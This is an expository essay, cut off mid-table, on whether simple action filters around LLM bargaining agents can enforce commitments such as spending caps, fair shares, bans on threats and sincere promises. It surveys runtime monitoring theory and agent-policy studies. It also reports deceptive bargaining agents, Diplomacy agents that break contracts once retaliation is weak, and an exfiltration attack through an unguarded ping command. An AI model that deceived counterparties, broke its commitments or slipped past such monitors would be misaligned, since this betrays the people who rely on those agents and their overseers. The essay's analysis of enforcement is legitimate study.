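# Can a simple action filter enforce a bargaining commitment stated in terms of outcomes, meanings or intentions?

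## What a bargaining commitment says and what a filter sees

Bargaining is any attempt to settle a dispute over how to divide something when both sides would prefer some deal to none. Software agents built on large language models now bargain for people and firms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents closed 186 deals in ordinary English without asking a human to approve any of them. Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

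An agent in that position may want to make a bargaining commitment, which is a binding restriction on its own future offers, acceptances, messages or threats, meant to influence the agent on the other side (the counterparty). One simple way to make such a commitment is to use an action filter, a small program outside the agent that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules. The filter works on numbers and strings, but many commitments worth making concern fair shares, threats or good faith, and it is not obvious that a filter can enforce these.

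### Why an agent would tie its own hands

Suppose Alice and Bob must split 100 and get nothing if they disagree. Each would rather have a small share than nothing, so whatever Alice demands, Bob can reason that she would settle for less, and she can reason the same way about him. The economist Thomas Schelling described this regress in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), along with a way out of it, which is for one side to gain by giving up options. If Alice makes it impossible for herself to accept less than 60, and Bob knows this, he can only choose between 40 and nothing, so he takes the 40.

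In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows it is false. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. Because the bet makes his claim true, he only has to show it to the seller to be believed.

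Showing a commitment to the other party matters as much as making it. If Alice has bound herself to 60 and Bob thinks she is bluffing, he holds out for 50, she cannot accept, and both get nothing. She would have done better with no commitment. Schelling imagines two parties bargaining by letter who each sign a final offer before the other's arrives. The offers are incompatible and there is no sale, although neither party made a mistake it could have seen at the time.

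Two of his other observations apply to software almost unchanged. First, a buyer's representative is in a strong position if the representative has fixed instructions, the directors cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows all this. An action filter is a set of fixed instructions of that sort. Second, the bet has a weak point, because the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. A filter's corresponding weak point is whoever has permission to edit it.

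### Commitments between AI agents

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) adapts this picture to AI agents that can commit in ways people cannot. The model has two phases. In the second, the agents credibly report their demands to each other and what each will do if the talks fail, such as walk away or start a conflict. They split the resource if their demands are compatible and carry out their fallbacks if not. Each agent chooses its *program* beforehand, which is the procedure that determines what it reports. A program can be conditional. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

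An action filter would apply in the earlier phase, before an agent settles on a whole program. In this phase, the agent can commit to constraints on whatever program it ends up with. DiGiovanni's example is a commitment never to accept less than 50%. The agent makes the constraint verifiable and tries to communicate it. This is less demanding than publishing a complete strategy, because the agent can still bargain however it likes within the constraints.

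Being able to commit does not guarantee a deal. In a follow-up, *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why Bob would not read Alice's program before choosing his own. Alice has a reason to add a line demanding more from anyone who looked first, since looking suggests a willingness to adapt. Bob can foresee this, so he may prefer to commit without looking and risk a clash. A hard limit in a filter therefore carries a risk of a clash even when the filter works perfectly.

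The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni grants that reality will differ, but doubts that this matters much for the remedies against conflict that the model is meant to inform. It matters a great deal for someone building a filter, because the filter is supposed to make the commitment credible, and because private information can determine whether an offer breaks the commitment, as clause B below shows.

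### How the filter works

The filter would control a learned agent, a neural-network system that proposes actions. In Liang and Xu's experiments, language models bargained with one another as buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations. Each proposal had a fixed format: the word "propose", a quantity, a payment and a short message to the other side. There was also a private field for the agent's reasoning, which the other side never received. A filter on such an agent would intercept each proposal before it took effect. It would then apply one or more predicates, which are yes-or-no questions such as "is the payment above 100?", to the proposal and the trace, the recorded sequence of actions and results so far.

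If the answers are acceptable, the offer goes out and joins the trace. If not, nothing happens in the outside world. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle for tool calls: the monitor suspends the call, works out what state it would produce, and checks that state against the policy. If the monitor blocks the call, it discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so the agent can try something else. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) formally defines a gate as a computable function that maps past effects, the proposed action and any classifier scores to a verdict. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute a different one.

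An instruction in the agent's prompt is no replacement for a filter. Liang and Xu instructed every agent in its prompt not to accept a contract on which it would lose money, but 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest tier of models still ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest, so a firm with a good model hardly needs a filter to catch bad arithmetic. It may still need one to show the other side that it will keep its commitment. Liang and Xu suggest, as a question for later research, that automatic profit checks might serve as credible commitments.

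A network's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave in a negotiation with higher stakes, and reading its weights does not help much. The network is opaque, meaning that an inspector cannot tell from examining it what it will do in untested cases. A more intelligent inspector may not be able to tell either. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that biologists know the complete wiring of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but still mostly don't understand how the worm works. A mechanism simple enough to be unambiguous from outside avoids this problem, because the counterparty can study it instead of the mind behind it.

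A few hundred lines of rules are attractive because a counterparty could read all of them in an afternoon. Computer security has long relied on small trusted components, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the same strategy to AI agents. The model is treated as untrusted, and the guarantees depend on a small trusted part that checks every request. *SoK*, by Jain, Baig and colleagues, compares Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, with the Linux kernel. Xen had half a million lines of code and 24 publicly recorded vulnerabilities over about eight years, while Linux had 12 million lines and 903 vulnerabilities. The comparison is crude, because far more people look for holes in Linux, but a bargaining filter could be a thousand times smaller than Xen.

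Besides reading the filter's rules, the counterparty has to know that every action passes through them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but by mistake let the network command "ping" run without it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attack used ping to send out secret keys. A buyer's agent with a spending cap on its payment tool would have the same weakness if it had a second way to pay that the filter didn't check.

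### The gap

The phrase "semantic gap" came into computer security in the early 2000s, in research on virtual machines. A monitor outside the machine has direct access only to memory bytes and processor registers, but the security policies people want are about files and processes. Jain and colleagues explain that the monitor has to find the right regions of memory and interpret the raw bytes just to list the running programs.

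*AgentSight* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents. An instruction to find and fix a bug in a login module appears to the operating system as separate file reads, compiler runs and test runs, and no single event identifies the purpose. In bargaining, the low-level facts are amounts, recipients, tool names and strings of text, but the commitment concerns shares, threats or sincerity.

The filter could be given a record that already states the purpose of each action, but it would then rely on whatever wrote the record to state that purpose correctly. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a checker that ties each payment to a structured statement of what the user wants, so it can catch anyone who later swaps the recipient. But if an earlier component misread the user and the statement names the wrong recipient, the checker still approves the payment.

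### A buyer with four clauses

Consider a firm whose agent buys parts from a supplier's agent. The firm wants to bind its agent to four clauses:

- (A) Never pay more than 100 in total.
- (B) Never accept less than 40% of the gains from trade.
- (C) Never threaten.
- (D) Never make a promise it does not intend to keep.

To enforce Clause A, the filter needs only the proposed action and the record. It keeps a running sum and allows a payment *x* if the sum plus *x* is at most 100. After a deposit of 60, it allows a payment of 40 but blocks one of 45. Ray gives a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, as an example of a policy that a gate can check from the data alone. The filter must also count delivery charges and payments in other currencies towards the total.

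Clause B depends on a hidden fact. The gains from trade are the difference between what the parts are worth to the buyer, *v*, and what they cost the seller, *c*. At a price *p*, the buyer's share of the gains is (*v* − *p*) / (*v* − *c*), so requiring a share of at least 40% means requiring *p* ≤ 0.6*v* + 0.4*c*. Suppose the parts are worth 120 to the buyer. If they cost the seller 50, the highest permitted price is 92, and if they cost 20, it is 80. An offer at 90 therefore complies with the clause in the first case and breaks it in the second, although the text of the offer is identical in both.

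The seller has the reverse problem because it does not know *v*. It could read every line of the filter and still not be able to work out the buyer's limit, or whether the buyer entered an honest value. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) separates this problem from credibility, since a device can faithfully carry out its commitment on inputs that do not match the true state of the world.

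Checking clause C requires working out what a text means. "If we can't settle this by Friday we'll go to another supplier" may be useful information about the buyer's alternatives. The same sentence may be a threat when a dominant customer sends it to a supplier close to bankruptcy. "It would be a pity if your other customers heard about the late deliveries" contains no word that a list could sensibly ban. A predicate whose answer depends on meaning is a *semantic predicate*. Ray's example is whether an email contains personal information. To answer that question, the gate has to rely on a *judge*, a learned classifier or language model that is sometimes wrong.

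Removing the message field would eliminate the problem, but messages affect the bargain. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numbers, the buyer's average share in deals between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

Whether an agent breaks clause D depends on what it intends when it speaks. "Give us this price and we'll order again in the spring" is an honest promise if the agent intends to order again. If it doesn't, it breaks the clause as soon as it makes the promise. Whether it reorders in the spring doesn't prove what it intended, because an honest buyer may lose its funding and a dishonest one may find it convenient to reorder.

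A seller has good reason to want this kind of protection. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested language models in bargains where one side knew more than the other. The informed agents were systematically dishonest, and the uninformed ones were mildly credulous. Lying did not get the informed agents better deals, but training agents to get better bargaining results made them even less honest. The experiment measured false and misleading statements, which are easier to check than insincere promises, and its judge had complete information about both sides. A filter in a live negotiation would have to detect insincere promises without that information.

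### Two ways to be wrong

A *miss* is a violation that the check lets through, and a *false block* is an action that the commitment permits but the check stops. The miss rate is the share of violations missed, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions blocked. Permitted actions can far outnumber violations, so a small false-block rate can still mean many false blocks. If 20 of 1,000 messages are threats, a judge with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate stops 18 threats, misses 2, and also stops 49 of the 980 harmless messages.

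It is easy to reduce one error rate to zero. A filter that blocks everything misses no violations, for example, but it also prevents every purchase. Ray calls a gate *sound* if no sequence of proposals can get a violation past it, and *transparent* if it never interferes with a sequence that complies. A commitment device should be both. The designer can achieve this for clause A, but for clause C must accept more of one error to get less of the other.

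Who is hurt by a miss depends on the clause. When a payment of 110 gets past the filter for clause A, the buyer loses money to the seller. The buyer may also be hurt in the longer run, because a seller who learns that the cap sometimes fails has a reason to keep pushing for a higher price. A missed threat under clause C hurts the seller, and the buyer loses the trust that the clause was meant to earn.

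False blocks stop deals that both sides wanted. Suppose the seller's cost is 50 but the filter estimates it at 20. The filter then blocks an offer at 90 that would have left the buyer 30 better off and the seller 40. The seller can't tell this from hard bargaining and may well come down to 80, giving up 10 because of the filter's error. A buyer might not mind a filter that errs in that direction, so the seller needs to know the false-block rate as well as the miss rate before it treats a refusal as a commitment to fair shares.

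## What a rule-based filter can enforce exactly

Of the buyer's four clauses, only the spending cap (clause A) can be enforced by a filter without misses or false blocks. To avoid both errors, a filter must be able to tell, from the trace and the proposed action alone, whether the action would break the clause for good, and it must do so before the action takes effect. Clause B is also about money, so the subject of the clause does not explain the difference.

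### Violations that show in time

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program and halt it before any step that would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

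Schneider derived the limits of these monitors from that lack of information. Whether a run of the program is acceptable must depend on that run alone, because the monitor observes only one run. If an unfinished run is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too, because the program might stop there. And every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never have a point at which to intervene. A policy that meets these conditions is a *safety property*.

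"Never pay more than 100 in total" is a safety property because once the payments add up to 105, the buyer has broken the clause whatever it does next. "After we call an offer final, we make no further offer" is also a safety property, and the filter needs only one bit of memory to enforce it. This clause has the same structure as Schneider's own example, in which a program may not send messages after it has read a file.

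Such rules can also use data from earlier steps. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine for AI agents that can restrict a money transfer to people and amounts in the transaction list the agent has already read. A buyer's filter could similarly allow a payment only if it matches an offer that the trace records as accepted.

### The spending cap in full

The filter for clause A keeps its running sum in one counter, *spent*, and a blocked payment leaves the counter unchanged. Suppose the agent proposes payments of 60, 25, 20 and 15:

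| Proposed payment | Test | Verdict | *Spent* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 | allow | 60 |
| 25 | 60 + 25 = 85 | allow | 85 |
| 20 | 85 + 20 = 105 | block | 85 |
| 15 | 85 + 15 = 100 | allow | 100 |

The filter never misses a violation. The counter starts below 100 and changes only when the new value is at most 100, so it can never pass 100, even if the agent is trying to get around the cap. The filter also never blocks a payment in a sequence whose running total stays within 100. As long as it has allowed every earlier payment in the sequence, the counter equals the running total, so the next payment passes the test too. Neither argument depends on the neural network that proposes the payments, so the seller can follow both without knowing anything about it.

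The arguments hold only if payments cannot be negative and the filter adds each amount to the counter before the payment goes out. If negative payments were allowed, the agent could "pay" −50 to make room for more. If the filter waited for the bank to confirm, the agent could follow a deposit of 60 with two quick payments of 40, and the filter would test both against 60.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) handle the timing problem by recording a reservation before each tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. They wrote their filter in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs about them, and proved that it allows a call only when the rules, as formally defined, permit it. The rules took up only 583 lines. On simulated customer-service tasks, five language models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without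 the filter and none with it.

They also built a search for permitted alternatives to refused actions. For example, if an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can return 40, with a proof that the policy allows it, provided a smaller amount is enough for the task. They tested the search on recorded refusals, but the running filter does not yet use it.

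### Holding an action back

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what a monitor gains if it can also suppress an action and insert it later. They call a monitor that can do both an *edit automaton*.

Their example is a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, in either order. This is not a safety property, because a later payment repairs the violation of taking apples without having paid. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce the rule, because when a customer takes apples first, it must allow or stop the action before it is clear whether the customer will pay. An edit automaton can hold the action back until the customer pays, then release both actions together, so a customer who never pays gets no apples.

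Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to programs that run forever. They showed that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, given mild conditions such as a way to decide whether a finite trace is valid. Under a renewal property, an infinite trace is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid beginnings. In the market, this means the accounts keep returning to balance.

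This extra power is of little use for offers and messages, because it depends on the monitor being able to pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. Similarly, a seller cannot respond to an offer that the buyer's filter is still holding. Ligatti and colleagues had already proved that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if each valid action must go out before the monitor considers the next and the program may attempt actions in any order. Holding actions back makes more sense at settlement, where an escrow service can keep the money and the goods until it has both.

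### The exact boundary

Ray's theorem, from July 2026, concerns filters that must decide before an irreversible action occurs. The rules may refer to amounts, names and other data, and may use a fixed list of predicates, which the theorem assumes are always evaluated correctly. Under that assumption, a filter can enforce a nonempty policy without error if and only if the policy is a safety property and the filter's memory model can recognize the permitted finite histories.

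"Without error" means that the filter is both sound (it blocks every violation) and transparent (it leaves compliant proposals unchanged). Transparency applies at every step, so the filter also cannot delay a compliant action. "Nonempty" excludes a policy that no behaviour could satisfy. The memory model consists of a fixed number of internal states and stored values, plus counters, possibly including one for each recipient. Ray also gives a version for any computable filter, whose second condition is that a program can decide whether a finite history is permitted.

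One direction of the proof is by construction. Suppose a machine with the right kind of memory can recognize the permitted histories. The filter runs this machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the machine in a forbidden state. The filter is sound because a safety property can only be broken at a definite step, which the filter blocks. It is transparent because a compliant history never puts the machine in a forbidden state. The cap filter is an example, with the counter as the machine.

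For the other direction, suppose a filter is sound and transparent but the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless history *x* violates the policy even though every finite beginning of *x* is also the beginning of some compliant history. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of *x* one at a time. Transparency requires the filter to allow each action in a compliant history that matches *x* up to and including that action. The filter's decision depends only on the past and the proposal, which are the same in both histories, so it must also allow the action in *x*. It therefore allows all of *x*, which contradicts soundness.

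This argument needs soundness in Ligatti and colleagues' sense, which requires everything the filter lets through to satisfy the policy. Ray's formal definition counts only violations that become final after finitely many steps. By assumption, *x* contains no such violation, so the written proof needs a small correction.

The last step is to show that the filter's memory is enough to recognize the permitted histories. We can run the filter on any finite history and reject the history as soon as the filter interferes. This procedure accepts exactly the permitted histories, so the filter itself can recognize them.

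Ray shows that a filter cannot enforce any additional policies by substituting a different action or by deciding partly at random. Substitution can still be worthwhile, because a smaller permitted payment may be more useful to both sides than a refusal.

### Checking the rules before trusting them

A seller who receives a copy of the buyer's filter will want to know whether its rules can ever block anything. For some rule languages, no general method can answer this. Ray considers rules with two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, which are enough to simulate any computer program. So for any program, one can write a rule set that reaches its forbidden state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

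Such a filter is easy to run because it only has to carry out one step at a time, but it is difficult to inspect beforehand. A buyer could publish rules that look strict but never block anything, and the seller would have no method guaranteed to detect this.

Spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after access is revoked" can be written in a language that is easier to analyze. Its counters only go up, and each test compares one counter, or that counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. The rules for one recipient do not depend on the records of another. For this language, Ray proves that a program can always determine whether the rules can be broken, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, though it may take a long time in bad cases.

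The proof reduces the number of cases to check. Under a cap of 100, totals of 101 and 5,000 have the same consequences, so the analysis can treat every total above 100 as 101. That leaves 102 values, from 0 to 101. If the filter applies the same cap to every supplier and keeps a separate counter for each, the analysis needs to examine only one supplier, because the counters do not affect one another.

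Some useful bargaining rules fall outside this language. "Never concede more in total than the seller has conceded" is a safety property, and a filter can enforce it by comparing two running totals. But Ray notes that if counters can be compared with each other, counters that only go up can be as powerful as counters that also go down. A reader can easily understand this one rule, but a large set of such rules might be impossible to analyze. A firm that wants to use its filter to persuade others therefore has a reason to use only caps and simple flags, even though it could enforce more.

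### Promises to act

Suppose the buyer commits to the rule that "every concession will eventually be answered by one". Here a concession is any change to a standing offer that favours the other side, so the filter can recognize one. The seller comes down from 110 to 105, and the buyer repeats its offer of 80 for a hundred rounds. The buyer has not broken its commitment, because it could still concede in round 101. The rule is a *liveness property*, meaning that something must eventually happen and no finite trace proves a violation. The history in which the buyer never concedes is an *x* of the kind used in Ray's proof. To stop that history, a filter would have to block one of the repeated offers, and it would then also block that offer in a negotiation where the buyer would have conceded next.

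An edit automaton would not help here, because the seller's concession is not an action that the buyer's filter can hold back. Schneider describes a similar limit for a service provider. A monitor can require that once a customer has paid, the provider does nothing except serve that customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the provider can stop. Tiffany and colleagues accept the same limit in their engine, which has no forbidden tool call to block if an attacker persuades the agent to stop working.

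If the buyer promises to answer each concession within 24 hours, the deadline makes the promise a safety property, because anyone with a reliable clock can tell when the buyer has broken it. The filter still cannot enforce the promise, because it can block the agent's proposals but cannot make the agent propose a concession in time. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Every violation appears in a finite trace, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by preventing further steps.

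The buyer could likewise change its commitment, promising to send at most two messages after the seller concedes before making a concession of its own. The filter would then block a third message unless it improved the buyer's offer. This would protect the seller from a buyer that keeps sending messages without improving its offer, but a buyer that stopped sending messages would not be breaking the rule.

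This rule could also conflict with others. Suppose the filter forbids offers above 100, and the buyer has already offered 100 when it next owes a concession. The concession rule blocks every message that does not raise the offer, and the price limit blocks any higher offer. Schneider showed that monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, which here means blocking every message. A sensible designer would add an exception for a message that ends the talks.

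A filter cannot make a payment, so to guarantee payment on time, the buyer would need a mechanism that can act on its own, such as an escrow account set up to release the money on a certain date.

### Treating counterparties alike

Suppose the buyer also commits to treating all counterparties alike, and then pays one supplier 90. The record of that negotiation cannot show whether the buyer kept this commitment, because that depends on what it paid, or would have paid, another supplier in the same position.

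Clarkson and Schneider, in *Hyperproperties* (2009), named policies of this kind *hyperproperties*, meaning conditions on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. In one of their examples, a limit of one second on the mean response time in each run can be checked one run at a time, but the same limit on the mean over all runs cannot, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. *CertiFair* (2022) applies the same idea to neural networks. A search for cases where a network treats similar people differently has to compare pairs of inputs, because no single input can show the difference.

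A filter can enforce part of this commitment if all the buyer's negotiations pass through it. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built monitors that observe one long sequence of decisions and raise an alarm when two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. No later decision can remove such a pair from the log, so a rule that forbids these pairs is a safety property of the combined log.

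For example, the buyer could define suppliers as similar if they sell the same part in quantities within 10% of each other, and require that their unit prices differ by no more than 5%. After paying one supplier 90 per unit, the filter would block a deal at 80 with a similar one, even though the buyer would prefer the lower price. The filter would have to store all the earlier deals to compare each new one with them, which takes more memory than a single counter.

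This is weaker than the original promise. Gupta and colleagues prove that a system can be unfair in general and still produce a log with no violations, because the inputs that would expose the unfairness may never have arrived. A supplier that deals with the buyer only once might want to know what a rival would have been paid for the same order, but the log won't contain that price if no rival applied. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, and the supplier may disagree with the choice.

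Enforcement also depends on whether the negotiations take place together or one after another. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) gives a mechanism for a known number of traces that run in parallel. It also shows that enforcement is undecidable in general when traces arrive one at a time with no limit on their number, though it gives algorithms for safety properties. A buyer who meets new suppliers every month is in the second situation, and so has good reason to use a safety rule like the one about prices.

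### Where the gap enters

Consider these two rules:

- Block a payment if *spent* + *amount* exceeds 100.
- Block a message if it contains a threat.

The two rules are about equally long, and both forbid something that is complete as soon as it happens. Ray's theorem covers both because it assumes the predicates are answered correctly. The filter checks the first rule by adding two numbers, but it needs a judge for the second. Ray deals with fallible judges separately, using statistics.

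Policy languages can hide this difference. In the language that Tiffany and colleagues designed, a rule can use ordinary code to test an argument, a language model to answer a yes-or-no question (such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document), or both. Tiffany and colleagues describe the language-model tests as best-effort.

Predicates that look simple also need care, as the unguarded ping command showed. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one.

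Sankar and colleagues' filter let through no call that the formal rules forbid, but agents still appeared to break the original policy, which was written in English. A language model used as a judge flagged violations in 9.7% of episodes without the filter and 5.6% with it. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but some violations are to be expected even with the filter because the formal rules covered only the part of the policy that could be enforced through the tools.

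A proof that the filter applies its rules correctly does not show that it enforces the commitment. If a judge decides what counts as a threat, the filter exactly enforces only the rule "never send a message that the judge labels a threat". The same proof would hold if the judge answered "no" to every message, and the filter would then let every threat through.

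## Restating a commitment as a rule about actions

The buyer's firm could try to do without the judge by rewording each clause until every term refers to something the filter can test, such as a price, a recipient or the order of two steps. Each reworded clause would be a *proxy rule*, a rule about visible actions that stands in for a commitment about something less visible. If good proxy rules exist for most of the commitments that matter in bargaining, a small filter is enough, and the counterparty can read all of it.

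### Contracts as sets of moves

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In each round, they negotiate and then simultaneously submit orders for their armies and fleets. The rules do not make promises binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave software agents a way to sign contracts about the coming round.

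If *A* is the set of all actions open to a player, a contract selects a subset *R*, and the player breaks the contract exactly when it takes an action outside *R*. Checking for a breach is therefore a membership test. The contract doesn't have to list every action in *R*, because a short test can define it. Under what Kramár and colleagues call the Peace contract, an action is outside *R* if any of the player's units tries to:

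- move into a province that the other player occupies,
- enter or hold a supply centre that the other player owns (players win by owning most of these), or
- help another unit do either of these things.

A program can check all this from the map and the orders, without interpreting the word "peace" or judging whether the player is sincere. Detecting lies in players' chat messages, by contrast, requires a judgment about both meaning and belief. An agent can also apply the test to the output of its own neural network, which gives each action *a* a probability π(*a*). To guarantee that it keeps the contract, the agent sets the probability of every action outside *R* to zero and divides the others by their sum so that they add up to one.

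In Diplomacy, such a filter can also compel an action. Every unit gets an order each round, so a contract can require the unit in Piedmont to move to Marseilles by excluding every alternative. A filter can't compel a buyer's agent to act in this way, because the agent can always do nothing.

The Peace contract also forbids less than most people would expect from peace. A player may move an army into an empty province on the other player's border, unless that province is the other player's supply centre. The contract lasts one round, so a player can spend that round preparing to attack in the next without breaking the contract.

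Even so, in these 2022 experiments, agents that could sign binding contracts fixing every move on both sides won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. With Peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56%.

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated of these agents assumed its partner would comply and chose its best reply. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

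One remedy that has been tested is to punish players who break contracts. A sanctioning agent keeps its own contracts, but once another player (the deviator) breaks one with it, the agent chooses moves that maximize its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most players did this, deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. A deviator tuned to play against six sanctioning agents learned to wait until the gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.8% of its Peace contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. In games where it broke a contract, it did so in turn 82 on average, and those games lasted an average of 101 turns.

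Sanctions worked without players inspecting each other's programs, but they depended on the membership test, because a player can only punish a breach it can recognize. They were weakest near the end of the game, when there was little time left to punish anyone. A filter is equally strict in every round, which is a reason to want one even where reputation already keeps most agents to their commitments.

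### How many requirements fit

Diplomacy is a game with a fixed list of legal moves. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence closer to ordinary business. The researchers examined the written policies that AI agents have to follow in benchmarks. By their count, ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 95% of those 93 needed only simple checks. The most common check compared a tool call with the database before the call ran, for example to confirm that the person cancelling a ticket owns it.

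The three benchmarks differed considerably:

- In τ²-Bench, where agents handle airline bookings, code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements.
- In CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars, it could enforce 17 of 18.
- In MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records, it could enforce 34 of 57.

MedAgentBench had no such policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one. In the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share was 59 of 69, or 86%.

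These figures come from a favourable selection of benchmarks. Hong and colleagues began with 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 61% had no stated requirements, and another 24% had only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with the word left undefined. Only seven had clear, verifiable requirements, including τ²-Bench and CAR-bench. The 74% is therefore mostly a share of requirements already written in checkable form. "Bargain in good faith" and "never threaten" look much more like the vague goals.

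Hong and colleagues first planned to write rules for the benchmarks that lacked them, but abandoned the plan because the expected answers often conflicted. In one benchmark, an agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead was qualified, but to answer an almost identical question in another task. No rule could fit both tasks without changing the expected answers.

They also ran agents with and without the checks. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. The violation figures below give the share of tasks in which an agent without the checks broke at least one enforceable requirement.

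| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks switched on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the checks that define these violations also block them. Task success rose in every row, although the increases on τ²-Bench, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent gets an error message explaining which requirement it broke and often finds a permitted way to finish the task.

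Four kinds of requirement resisted this treatment:

- Requirements about persona and style, such as staying neutral with patients.
- Bans on making things up, such as giving no information that did not come from the user or a tool.
- Requirements to follow a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Requirements that need common sense, because a term in them is open to interpretation.

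Clause C, the ban on threats, is one of the requirements that need common sense. A clause against false claims would fall under the bans on making things up. The favourable figures therefore apply to the buyer's spending cap and to rules about who may approve what, and are little evidence about the clauses that are hard to enforce.

### Stronger and weaker restatements

When a commitment can't be restated exactly as a rule about actions, there can still be a substitute rule that a filter can check. A *stronger* rule blocks every action the commitment forbids, along with some it permits (false blocks). A *weaker* rule blocks no permitted actions but lets some forbidden ones through (misses).

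Clause B, the 40% share, gives an exact example. If the parts are worth 120 to the buyer, the highest price the clause permits is 80 when they cost the seller 20, and 92 when they cost 50. Suppose the firm knows only that the seller's cost is between 20 and 50. A price cap of 80 is a stronger restatement. It blocks every violation, but it also blocks a permitted deal at 90 when the seller's cost is 50. A cap of 92 is weaker. It blocks no permitted deal, but it allows a price of 90 when the seller's cost is 20, which leaves the buyer only 30% of the gains. A cap of 86 blocks some permitted deals and allows some violations.

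It is harder to tell which kind of error a restatement will make when the rule is about language. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline policy under which the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Whether a customer has explicitly asked is open to interpretation. They suggest a weaker but more precise rule, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation".

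This rule is both too strict and too loose. A customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" has asked for compensation, but the tool stays locked. And because the rule controls the payment of compensation rather than the offer, an agent could write "Reply 'compensation' if you would like a voucher". That is the kind of unprompted offer the policy forbids, and the customer's reply would unlock the tool.

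Under a stronger restatement, the airline would remove the tool and send every request for compensation to a human employee. The agent could then never pay out unasked, but the airline would lose the benefit of automating those cases. Hong and colleagues treat such choices as a trade-off between the cost of building a check and the risk that remains. In bargaining, the counterparty also has a stake in the choice because it may bear that risk.

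### Two ways to restate "never threaten"

The firm could restate clause C as a list of banned phrases, such as "or else", "you will regret" and "face the consequences". Or it could remove free text altogether, so that its agent can send only an offer with a part number, a quantity and a price. The two rules give different results:

| Message or action | Is it a threat? | Banned phrases | Numeric offers only |
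|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 80, or else your other customers will hear about this." | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| "It would be a pity if your other customers heard about the late deliveries." | Yes | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Ship by Friday, or else the parts will miss the boat." | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Could you deliver in two batches?" | No | Allowed | Blocked |
| The buyer lowers its offer by 5 after every refusal. | Arguably | Allowed | Allowed |

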